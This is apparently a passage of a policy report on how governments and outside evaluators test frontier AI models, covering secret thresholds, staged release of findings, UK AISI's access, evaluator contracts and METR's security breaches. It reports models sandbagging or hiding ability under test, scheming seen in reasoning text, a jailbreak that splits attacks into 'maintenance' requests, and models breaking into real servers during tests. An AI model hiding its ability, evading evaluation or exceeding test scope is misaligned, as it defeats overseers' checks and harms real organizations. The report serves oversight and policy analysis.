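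There is no evidence that anything like that has happened, but the example shows what publishing the criteria for trusted partners would prevent. It also shows that the criteria could be published without releasing any test questions.

Secrecy can also waste safety work. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers, and within about six weeks OpenAI and two outside groups had published detailed accounts of the incident. Protect Democracy argues that the people now designing defenses against such behavior cannot know whether the government tests for it, or whether their defenses duplicate or conflict with federal requirements.

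### Items, thresholds, results and procedure

The arguments for secrecy do not apply equally to every part of testing, though people on both sides often argue about whether "the testing" as a whole should be secret. The test items are the tasks and their answers. The threshold is the score at which a model is covered. The results show what a particular model did. The procedure determines who tests, who decides, how long it takes and who gets early access.

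| | What secrecy protects | What secrecy prevents | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | Unrepaired flaws and the test's future usefulness | Outside experts finding bad tasks | Keep secret, but let cleared outsiders check a sample |
| Threshold | Some protection against gaming | Planning by developers and checks on consistency | Publish an approximate version |
| Results | Weaknesses that nobody has repaired yet | Repairs, warnings and informed choices between models | Release different amounts to different people, and more after repairs |
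| Procedure | Storage sites, access controls and some partners' names | Checks by Congress, courts and excluded companies | Publish with narrow redactions |

It is hardest to tell whether thresholds are classified. The order applies the word "classified" to the benchmarking process, and Axios reported that the threshold is classified too. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), Protect Democracy interprets the order as classifying only the method.

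An attacker would learn almost nothing from the number in the invented test, 30 tasks out of 50, without seeing the tasks. A developer could use the number if it had similar tasks to practice on. It might keep its model's real ability below 30, which is presumably what the government wants, or it might train the model to hide its ability whenever it seems to be under test. Keeping the number secret is a poor defense against such hiding, because a company that can make its model fail on purpose can make it fail badly enough that the exact number doesn't matter. Testers would do better to look for the deception directly, for example by giving the model extra training on similar tasks and seeing whether its score jumps.

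The drawback of publishing an exact number is that a company could stop at 29 and leave its customers to add software tools that take the model past 30. An approximate threshold ("a model that completes somewhat more than half of our intrusion tasks") gives developers most of what they need for planning and leaves the NSA room to deal with borderline cases. The government would also need to publish a few sample tasks so that developers could relate the phrase to their own models.

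A secret threshold may not stay secret for long. Suppose five models score 41, 48, 55, 62 and 70 on a public cyber test, and outsiders learn that only the last two are covered. If the public test ranks models much as the classified one does, the threshold must correspond to a public score between 55 and 62. Each new decision can narrow the range. Outsiders can infer even unannounced decisions, because a company that opens a model only to trusted partners strongly hints that the model is covered.

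The arguments for secrecy support some of the government's actions since June better than others. Classifying test items is easy to defend. The halt to CAISI's reports covered results of every kind, including evaluations of Chinese models whose weights were already public. The government also withheld the framework, which sets out procedure, and the case for keeping procedure secret is the weakest. Some details, such as where the government keeps a company's model, deserve protection, but officials could redact those and release the rest.

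### One result written for four audiences

A graded release gives each audience the part of a result that it can use. Suppose that cleared testers have examined Model K and written this invented report:

> TOP SECRET. Without safeguards, Model K completed 33 of 50 intrusion tasks, above the threshold of 30. It completed 9 of 12 attacks on controllers that run pumps in water plants. Two of the nine used a flaw that the manufacturer does not know about. With safeguards, it completed 6 of 50, each time after testers split the attack into small requests and described them as maintenance. Model K is a covered frontier model.

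The developer gets its version first, and it should be one that uncleared engineers can read:

> UNCLASSIFIED, FOR THE DEVELOPER ONLY. Model K is a covered frontier model. It completed about two-thirds of our intrusion tasks without safeguards and 6 of 50 with them. In all six, testers split the attack into small requests and described them as maintenance. We attach 40 invented conversations that show the pattern. We will test a repaired version within five working days of receiving it.

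The developer loses little by not learning about the water plants, because the weakness is in how the safeguards handle a series of innocent-looking requests, whatever the target.

The agencies that protect water plants need nearly the opposite. They can't repair the model, but they can get the plants ready:

> SECRET, FOR AGENCIES RESPONSIBLE FOR WATER AND CYBERSECURITY. A new AI model completed most of the attacks we tried on controllers that run pumps in water plants. The developer plans to give the model to trusted partners on October 12. Advise plants to disconnect these controllers from the internet before then. You may share this advice, but not the reason for it, with operators who have no clearance.

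The last sentence gives advance approval of the kind that might have helped the FBI analyst in 2001. Details of the unrepaired flaw should go to the manufacturer, perhaps through the software-flaw clearinghouse that the same order created.

Legislators mostly need to judge the program, so their version covers several months:

> UNCLASSIFIED, FOR CONGRESS. From July to September we assessed eight models and found that three were covered. Our testers got past the safeguards of two, and both developers made repairs before release. Assessments took 16 days on average. A cleared outside reviewer repeated a sample of our tests and disagreed with one of our eight decisions. We did not change the threshold. The intelligence committees have the full results.

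A member of Congress could ask about that disagreement without knowing anything about water pumps. The report should also include the legal authority for the program, which the administration has so far withheld.

The public and outside researchers would get theirs when the developer releases the model:

> PUBLIC. Model K is a covered frontier model, meaning it could give substantial help with cyberattacks if its safeguards failed. We tested it for 14 days, with and without safeguards. We found a way to bypass the safeguards, and the developer fixed the flaw. The same bypass failed in a second test, but others may exist. We have also published a description of our testing method and ten tasks we no longer use.

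Releasing retired tasks is a good compromise that lets researchers check whether the tasks work and how testers scored them. Before releasing them, the agency should make sure that manufacturers have repaired any real flaws used in the tasks and that the tasks do not reveal their replacements.

This version assumes that the repair worked. If it fails, or the developer releases the model without waiting, the agency has to choose between embarrassing a developer that volunteered for testing and leaving users unaware. The agency should decide which it will do before testing starts. One option is to publish on the release date, with a short statement that testers still had concerns, unless a named official gives Congress a written reason for delay. This rule would also make it harder for the White House to suppress an awkward result.

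Someone should then read all the versions together, as an attacker might. In this example, the advice sent to water plants sets a deadline of October 12, the same day Model K goes to its trusted partners. If news of that launch gets out, an attacker who also sees the advice could guess what Model K is good at. The agencies could avoid this by sending the advice a week earlier, without a deadline tied to the launch, and by also sending it to factories that use the same controllers.

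## Sharing models and findings between allied governments

British and Japanese water plants may use the same controllers as American ones, so allies would want the warning about Model K too. An ally can ask the company for the model and test it, or request the findings from the government that has already tested it. Governments can share classified findings through intelligence partnerships such as the Five Eyes, subject to the third-party rule, but these partnerships give no government a right to a private company's model.

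Britain gets models directly from companies, through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The leading companies it deals with are mostly American, so its access depends on the US government's tolerance as well as the companies' goodwill.

### What the UK institute sees and whom it tells

Britain founded UK AISI in November 2023. The country's AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that it had over a hundred technical staff. Developers voluntarily let it test models before and after release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that the institute cannot compel access unless Parliament passes a law giving it that power. *MPs on AI* (Rowe) reports that in 2024 a committee of MPs found the institute had been unable to test certain models before release, and asked the next government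 to name any companies that had refused.

The institute shares the most with developers, testing their safeguards and suggesting repairs, but other parts of the British state also receive its findings. It tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their launch in June 2026, and the government then worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's technical authority on cybersecurity, to advise companies and regulators. A minister told the House of Lords that many basic protections would also make the new models less effective for attackers, according to the parliamentary record, Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government can give that kind of advice to anyone because it does not reveal how a model failed.

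The institute cannot stop a release. In the same debate, a peer said that the institute had found ways around the two models' safeguards before launch, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister did not dispute this or say whether Anthropic had fixed the weaknesses before release. In January, Narayan had been asked a similar question about a model that might help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. He cited laws on particular sectors and the institute's partnership with the companies.

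The public hears less, because the government refuses to give a "running commentary" on which models the institute has received. It cites commercial and security sensitivities, though the institute aims to publish results where it can, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ministers apply this rule flexibly, since one of them named both Anthropic models in the Lords five months later. But the rule makes an interruption in testing hard for outsiders to detect. Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 that the institute had tested over 30 models, and he gave the same figure in Parallel Parliament in April 2026. Officials had probably reused an old sentence, but a member of Parliament who relied on the total could not have told whether testing had stopped for six months.

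UK AISI's place inside government gives it access to expertise that companies lack. When ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in 2025, they said it would draw on the NCSC and work with the national security community, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. A tester with the right clearance can therefore ask a government weapons scientist whether a model's answer is correct. As in the United States, the scientist's agency would still have to approve what the developer is told.

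That position also has a drawback. To the White House, UK AISI is part of a foreign government, so giving it an unreleased American model is partly a question of foreign policy. A private evaluator might avoid that problem, but it would find it harder to get classified advice.

### Joint tests and the international network

The closest cooperation has been between UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI. NIST (2025) reported in September that the two had worked together on the security of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and that both companies had described specific improvements as a result. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, the companies gave the testers deep access to their systems. Because each company dealt with both governments, neither government had to pass the other a model it had received in confidence.

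The Americans also gain from this arrangement, which should help it last, as mutual benefit has helped the older intelligence partnerships last. CAISI's successor has a far smaller budget than UK AISI, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

The wider group of institutes cooperates less closely. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help, and in 2024 governments agreed to form an international network. Members have been most willing to share methods. UK AISI publishes Inspect, its software for running tests, as open source, and several other national institutes use it. Sharing methods also helps companies, which could otherwise face what CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, describes as a patchwork of overlapping tests and standards.

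Members have also run tests together. Their first joint exercise, in late 2024, used Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had already published, so each institute could run its own copy and compare scores with the others. This is a good way to check whether two teams measure the same thing, but it does little to prepare them for handling a dangerous result from a confidential model.

The governments seem to have withheld unreleased models, along with classified tests and results. Narayan told Reuters that Britain shared early access to frontier models only with the United States, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. If UK AISI finds a weakness in an unreleased model, a Japanese tester who wants to confirm it must therefore get the model from the company or wait for the launch. UK AISI could describe the weakness, but that might expose the company's secrets, and the tester still couldn't confirm it without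 the model.

### The June order on foreign nationals

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and to prevent foreign nationals from using them, whether they lived in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had launched both models three days earlier. The administration said it feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services could obtain them for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Officials believed they knew of a jailbreak that bypassed the safeguard that stops Fable from finding software flaws for attackers.

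Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said the process should be transparent and set out in law. To comply, it turned both models off for all users.

The June order extended the nationality barrier from classified information to a commercial product, whatever a person's task or record. In principle, it barred a British engineer who had helped build Mythos 5 from using it, but not an American with no technical training. US export law had long treated releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but companies had not previously had to apply that rule to a leading chatbot within 90 minutes.

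Anthropic's foreign staff also lost access. An AI company could prepare for another such order by listing the safety tasks that only foreign employees know how to do and training a US citizen to do each one. It could also ask the Commerce Department in advance for a license covering named safety staff.

The order would also have barred Anthropic from letting foreign evaluators check whether a repair to the jailbreak worked. UK AISI's testers would have been well placed to do this because they had examined both models before launch. When a peer asked whether Britain had sought assurances that Washington would lift the controls after a repair, the minister said only that the two governments were in touch.

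Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* describes the restrictions as later "partially lifted", but it is unclear which conditions remained. British testers had Mythos 5 again by July, so their exclusion lasted only weeks. That month, the model took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during one of their cyber tests.

### The September request

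The administration's next intervention was aimed more directly at the British. In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organizations without giving it to UK AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office said the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies, including Anthropic.

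On September 24, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the story the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic appeared to have complied, and OpenAI declined to comment. Two days before Politico's report, the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which were among the models affected, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

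A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. This reasoning has some merit, because whoever first gets a model that is good at finding software flaws has a head start in repairing or exploiting them. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, and the delay gave the British government less time to prepare.

The official also said that US review first "has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's testing history. It had tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their launch, and it was testing OpenAI's Astra model around the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. US testers may have finished with those models first, but then it is not obvious why the White House had to make a new request.

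The AI Security Institute kept working on the models it already had. According to its list of posts, it published a finding on September 28 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, and three days later it described security improvements to its own testing. Because the institute could still publish about older models, its publications did not reveal that the request had cut off its access to new ones.

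On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request after private lobbying by Narayan. Access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would resume, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Neither the White House nor the two companies named in the request immediately answered Reuters' questions about the change (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

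Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper stories. Mythos 5.1, probably the model that mattered most, had been out for at least five weeks by October 11, so the gap for that model was about twice as long.

In a speech the next day, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but did not commit to compulsory testing. Researchers and lawmakers had called in September for a law to put the institute on a statutory footing (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*), but in mid-November it still depended on goodwill. The institute's working relationship with Anthropic has survived. On October 23 Anthropic released *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside the institute's own report on the July test.

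The institute can also still warn its own government in public. In a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham dated November 29, it wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems. The government published the letter the following day, as Burnham called for international action, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute can draw general conclusions like these without any company's secrets, so it can keep issuing them even if it loses access to new models.

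### Choices for a smaller ally

A country with no frontier developer of its own has four main ways to get evidence about foreign models. They differ in what the country learns and in how soon it would notice if the evidence stopped coming.

| Arrangement | What the ally gets | What could stop it | First sign that it has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own agreement with the company | The model, and results it can check | The company changes its mind, or its government objects | A launch that the ally's testers did not see in advance |
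| A partner government's summary | Conclusions, perhaps based on classified knowledge | The partner stops sending reports or leaves more out | A scheduled report fails to arrive |
| A joint testing team | Shared work and informal warnings | Rules on nationality or clearance, or a political dispute | The ally's staff lose access or invitations |
| Legal powers | A right to demand information or access | The developer withdraws from the market, or its own government forbids it to comply | A refusal or a missed deadline |

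An ally with its own agreement should list every major launch and compare the list with the models it has received. In September, the clue was Anthropic's announcement limiting Mythos 5.1 to US organizations. But a model that a company uses only internally has no launch to compare. The agreement could therefore require the company to confirm each month that it has submitted every model above an agreed level of capability. If a government tells the company to withhold a model and keep quiet about it, the company can stop sending the confirmation. Some internet companies have used a similar device, known as a warrant canary, to hint that they have received secret court orders.

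Relying on a partner's summary takes little effort, and it may be the only way to benefit from tests that use another country's classified knowledge. But interruptions are hardest to notice with this approach, because silence may just mean that the partner found nothing. If reports arrive at random at an average rate of *r* a month, the chance of receiving none for *t* months is e^(−*rt*). At two reports a month, roughly CAISI's pace of testing up to May 2026, the chance of six weeks without a report is about 5%. If the partner passes on only a quarter of its findings, the ally would have to go six months without a report before the chance fell that low, and developers may have released several new models by then.

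A fixed reporting schedule solves most of this problem. If the partner must send the ally a numbered report every month, even if only to say it has nothing to share, the ally will notice a missing report within a month. The schedule won't reveal whether a report omits the worst finding, so the ally should also occasionally test a public model that the partner has tested and compare the results.

Joint teams give the quickest warning, since an analyst locked out of a shared system knows the same day. Colleagues who work together also tend to hear about a problem before anyone writes it up. But the partner can start a more sensitive project without telling the visitors, who would then keep attending meetings that no longer matter. The June order also showed that a rule on nationality can remove every foreign member of a team at once.

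The European Union has gone furthest in creating legal powers. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models, seek access to a model to evaluate it, and fine developers that do not cooperate. If a company ignores a formal request, officials have a dated record of it, which an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation may never get. But officials have to know that a model exists before they can ask for it, and the law probably gives them little power over a model like Mythos 5.1, which its developer offers only to organizations in the United States. If the US government forbids a company to provide what the Commission demands, the company has to break US or EU rules or keep the model out of Europe.

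Hosting the models in Britain would not help much either. Britain contains around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to the Oxford Martin School. The US government could also still forbid an American company to send the weights.

An agreement with the company is probably the best starting point for a country that can afford its own testers, because the testers can check what they receive. A scheduled summary from the US government adds little cost and covers what the testers are not allowed to know. Both arrangements can fail at once if Washington objects, as it did in September, so the ally should also try to get a promise from the US government. A useful promise would limit how long US review may delay the ally's testing, perhaps to the 30 days in the June executive order, and require officials to give written notice, with a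 reason, whenever they ask a company to withhold a model.

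## Giving outside evaluators access to company secrets

Private organizations, including METR, Apollo Research and the biosecurity group SecureBio, have also tested unreleased models. They have no legal power to demand a model or a document, so the company decides what they see. Evaluators can't answer most safety questions with only the access customers get, but a company that hands over a copy of the weights loses control of its most valuable secret. Structured access covers the options in between. Evaluators use the model or read company information through agreed tools, in agreed places and on agreed terms, without taking a copy away.

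In 2022 Toby Shevlane proposed structured access, which lets people use a powerful model without the developer publishing it. Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager applied the idea to outside researchers in 2023. The next year Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors cannot audit a model rigorously if they can only ask it questions and read its answers. They thought companies could give auditors more access without much danger, because an auditor can study a model's inner workings through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers.

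### What each kind of access can show

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and lets evaluators fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). With white-box access, they can examine and change everything inside the model. These levels cover only the model, so to examine the company, evaluators also need access to its documents and people.

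| Access | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | How the product treats a typical user | What the model could do if someone got past its safeguards |
| A model without safeguards | Roughly what a successful jailbreaker would get | Whether the safeguards work, or abilities the testers failed to draw out |
| Hidden reasoning text | Whether a poor result came from refusal, pretense or real inability | Considerations the model did not write down |
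| Fine-tuning | Dangerous abilities that ordinary prompts miss | How the company uses the model |
| Internal documents | Which tests the company ran and what it decided | Whether staff follow the documents |
| Staff interviews | How people make decisions in practice | Anything the staff do not know or will not say |
| Work on company premises or systems | Whether controls operate as described | Systems the company does not reveal |

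Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often hide this text from customers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that several evaluators received direct access to it. This helped them identify scheming that the final answers might not have revealed, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

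Grey-box access helps most when a dangerous answer is rare. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance. But some interfaces report the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word), so the evaluator can supply the harmful answer and multiply its token probabilities. If the answer has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.63 each, the evaluator can calculate from a single query that its probability is 0.63²⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. That is the probability of one exact wording, so the chance of some answer with the same content is higher.

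The same probabilities can help a thief, because researchers have used them to work out details of a model's size and architecture. Fine-tuning creates new secrets that the evaluator has to protect, because training a model to reveal dangerous abilities produces a dataset and techniques that would help an attacker.

An evaluator with access only to the model cannot tell whether the company tested it properly or ignored the results. The company may share very little about either. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once told METR only that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. With the full internal reports, an evaluator could check, for example, whether a company had published only the scores it got with safeguards switched on.

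Documents can occasionally be more useful to outside evaluators than access to the model. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with reviewers, and changed the final procedure in response to their feedback. It published which suggestions it adopted and its reasons for rejecting others. The reviewers probably improved the work more than a rushed experiment of their own would have, though they had to rely on OpenAI's account of what it had done.

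Evaluators can also work inside a company's systems, as METR and Redwood Research did when they tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI (2026) brought in the same two groups to assess its models' behavior after the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Outside evaluators also need enough time to use their access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Fine-tuning access is of little use to a team that has five days to build a dataset, train the model and test the result. But during a longer evaluation, the company may change the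 model so much that the evaluators have tested a version nobody will use.

### How far an auditor must take the company's word

An auditor's conclusion also depends on how much of the company's account the auditor has checked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Typical access | What could still escape the auditor |
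|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, its reasoning text, some documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to important systems, incident and decision records, interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs |
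| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine any decision | Sabotage of the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | All of this, plus hardware checks and short-notice inspections by independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

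After three weeks, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun some of the company's own tests and could confirm that the company followed its rules for a particular release. An AAL-3 auditor would account for the company's computing power to rule out a large undisclosed training run. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy someone who assumes the company will cheat whenever it can, such as a rival government checking compliance with a treaty.

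The higher levels examine the whole company because an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the danger. A public chatbot may be well controlled while staff use a more capable version with wider permissions. A company may also change a filter or add a tool the day after the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the conditions they were based on change.

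The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, it projected that with more investment AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027. Several of its authors work for organizations that could carry out such audits, which is a reason for some caution about how much auditing it recommends.

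Audits do not always fit one level of the scale. METR and Redwood had deep access to OpenAI's monitoring, but for only three weeks and to only one part of the company, so their work went beyond AAL-1 in depth but fell short of AAL-2 in time and breadth. Readers of an audit need to know how deep the access was, how long it lasted and how much of the company it covered.

### Safeguards borrowed from other industries

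Companies in other fields routinely show outsiders their secrets. Before a merger, two rivals may need to compare prices or customer lists that they cannot lawfully or safely exchange in full. They put the files in a "clean room", an isolated place for analysis, and appoint a "clean team" that may read them but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. An AI company could similarly let two evaluators read its training records on its premises under a stricter agreement. The two would tell their colleagues only what is necessary for the assessment.

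Brundage and colleagues also point to banking and nuclear power, where US regulators place inspectors inside important institutions. These inspectors may see at least as much as ordinary employees do. A company can also borrow simpler measures, such as issuing its own monitored laptops, splitting sensitive subjects between auditors, and creating accounts that expire automatically and log every file an evaluator opens.

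The evaluator's tests need protection as well as the company's secrets, because a company that can watch the tests can train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on the test material without consent. A company could break that promise without anyone noticing, so evaluators may add distinctive marker text to their tests and later check whether a model has learned it. Secure enclaves may eventually reduce the need for such promises.

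Members of a clean team cannot forget what they have read, so an evaluator who has seen one company's training method may later recognize a rival's mistake. Even a helpful hint to the rival would then reveal a trade secret. Accounting firms handle similar conflicts with waiting periods before staff move to a client, and with limits on how much income may come from one client, often 10% or 15% of annual fees. An AI evaluator would struggle to meet such a limit because there are so few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest a higher limit may be necessary, but the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard are a warning against setting it too high.

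### What the contract has to settle

OpenAI published excerpts from some of its agreements with evaluators in November 2025, which is unusual.

The scope clause should list the models, documents and staff that the evaluator may examine, and it also has to specify what the model may access during tests. In July 2026 the security firm Irregular told OpenAI's models to attack an invented target in a test that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI (2026) reported that the test was connected to the internet by mistake, the target's name matched a real website, and a model broke into the site. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in its own test that month, but had not told the models how they were allowed to use it. The evaluator also needs some freedom to widen the scope, because a document or an interview may reveal a problem that nobody expected when drafting the contract.

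The access period should start when the evaluator's accounts work, and the company should extend it if it replaces the model midway. Naming the evaluator's staff who may take part limits leaks and lets the company check for conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company. But if the company can reject any name without giving a reason, it can exclude effective critics.

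The two sides' interests differ most over publication. Under one of the agreements that OpenAI excerpted, an evaluator may publish noncommercial research after OpenAI has approved it in writing. Confidential information includes the evaluator's own findings, the terms of the agreement, and the outputs of any model OpenAI has not released to the public. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has approved reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular.

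Another excerpt lets researchers publish results from a version that OpenAI has made generally available, but not from other versions. A version without safeguards is normally never released to the public, so researchers still can't publish findings about it after the product launches. Confidentiality under that agreement lapses after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then findings about a frontier model are mostly of historical interest.

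An evaluator is usually much smaller than the company, so a leak could do more damage than the evaluator could pay for. The company might also sue over an honest finding that hurt its sales or share price. Brundage and colleagues worry that the risk of liability will lead auditors to avoid the most dangerous systems, and propose legal protection for those who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. A contract could provide part of this protection by capping damages for honest mistakes, though the company would then bear most of the cost of a careless leak.

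Access agreements need a separate clause for urgent findings. According to OpenAI, UK AISI detected the unauthorized activity in its July test on July 28 and contained it within about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI until August 3. The institute may have needed the time to establish which model had done what. Of the 19 events it identified, two involved an OpenAI model and the rest involved another developer's. In one of the two, OpenAI's model used a credential that the other developer's agent had left in public view. Giving either company a full account would therefore have disclosed something about the other's model.

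An evaluator bound by two confidentiality agreements could lose days asking each company for permission. OpenAI said it would review how it handles notification and escalation in outside tests. A clause such as this invented one would settle the matter beforehand:

> The evaluator will tell the company's security contact about any serious danger within 24 hours. If the danger affects another developer, the evaluator may tell that developer what it needs to know to contain it. If the company has not responded within five days, the evaluator may inform the government body named in Annex B. None of these steps requires the company's approval.

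The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published allow disclosures that a law or court order requires, but contain no general exception for warning people about a danger. The full contracts may have one.

### How METR keeps other people's secrets

METR sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". The levels cover information about its funding, policy work and relationships with developers, as well as about models. Each Slack channel and document carries its level as a prefix, so staff do not have to remember it. Software stops them from sharing a document outside METR unless someone has marked it for sharing.

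METR protects information about unreleased models most tightly. Only the researchers evaluating a model can prompt it or read its answers. They also make a secret copy of METR's agent and analysis code for each evaluation, because changes made to suit an unreleased model could reveal something about it. METR publishes its agents, and core staff can read the analysis code. Staff use animal codenames for both models and developers, as in the "playful-panda lab".

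New METR employees practice answering sensitive questions in live mock interviews. METR also logs and reviews slips and near misses, and praises people who handle secrets carefully.

METR restricts what staff may say about developers. An employee may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, or that one model did better than another in METR's results. Outside official communications, the employee should not say that no company has anything close to a certain ability, because that claim would also cover unreleased models and listeners would reasonably assume the speaker had seen some. For much the same reason, METR warns staff against forecasting on public prediction markets on subjects they may have inside knowledge about.

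These rules limit how much METR's staff can criticize each other's work. If only three people can read a model's answers, no one else can notice when those three misread them. METR reduces the problem by letting most of its staff see its methods and tasks, so colleagues can criticize a test without knowing which model it was used on.

### A stolen key and an exposed database

In March 2026 a METR researcher with no access to sensitive material ran AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an application that AI had largely written. The application was supposed to require a Google login, but a fault silently disabled the login check, and for several days anyone on the internet could reach the server. An attacker found it and obtained the key to the AI provider's service by asking an agent for it.

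The attacker used the key on public models for three weeks. This would have cost METR about $600,000, the top estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit, but the model's developer had given it free credits. METR did not notice at first because its own evaluations use huge amounts of computing and often produce odd errors. Because the credits were free, METR would not have seen the extra use on a bill, and it could not set a spending limit on the key.

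METR's compartments worked in this case. The researcher had no key to an unreleased model, so the attacker could not get one. The compartments worked less well in May, when the database that METR exposed by mistake contained some outputs from private models. After a tip about the hackers, METR took down nearly all its public services, including the faulty one, but restored that one a few days later without noticing the fault. METR believes that nobody took sensitive data in either incident.

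The May attack was still disruptive, because METR shut off its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. An evaluator with only a week to test a model before launch could lose most of that week to a similar shutdown, even if the attacker stole nothing.

METR had earned a security certification and used outside security consultants, so it was not especially careless. It has published far more about its failures than most organizations, and evaluators that have published nothing may have had worse ones. But small evaluators are at a disadvantage because their researchers build tools quickly and hold valuable credentials, and few of these evaluators can afford a security team like an AI company's. METR hired a security lead after the incidents and planned to add a full-time security engineer.

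AI companies can remove some of this burden by setting spending limits on the keys they issue, watching for unusual use, and keeping the most sensitive outputs on their own servers. Keeping outputs there also makes it easier for the company to watch the evaluator's work, so the contract should specify which logs the company may read.

### Deeper access and freedom to speak

Access to company secrets often limits what an evaluator can say publicly. A researcher who has tested only the public version of a model can usually publish without asking anyone. Once they have seen the version without safeguards and the company's internal reports, the company must approve much of what they write. Sharing general opinions also becomes risky, because listeners may take an offhand remark as inside information. METR tells staff to base any comments on developers only on public information, so the people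 who know most about a company's weaknesses may be unable to use that knowledge when they comment.

The evaluator also needs the company's goodwill for the next test. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate", and in practice each company decides when that is. OpenAI says payment never depends on the result of an assessment, which removes the most direct form of pressure. An evaluator may still suspect that a harsh report will mean less access next time. Readers would struggle to notice if this softened a report, because the reports they see come from evaluators the companies chose to admit. One developer told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it preferred not to identify the organizations it used.

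There is little public evidence of companies punishing evaluators for bad findings, and some evidence that evaluators can remain fairly independent. SecureBio has published reports on its pre-release assessments separately from the developers, including one on GPT-5.5, and plans to continue when that helps transparency. METR let several AI companies read its account of the security incidents before publication and made minor wording changes in response, but the published version still described METR's own embarrassing mistakes. That case does not show how much a company would let METR say about the company's mistakes.

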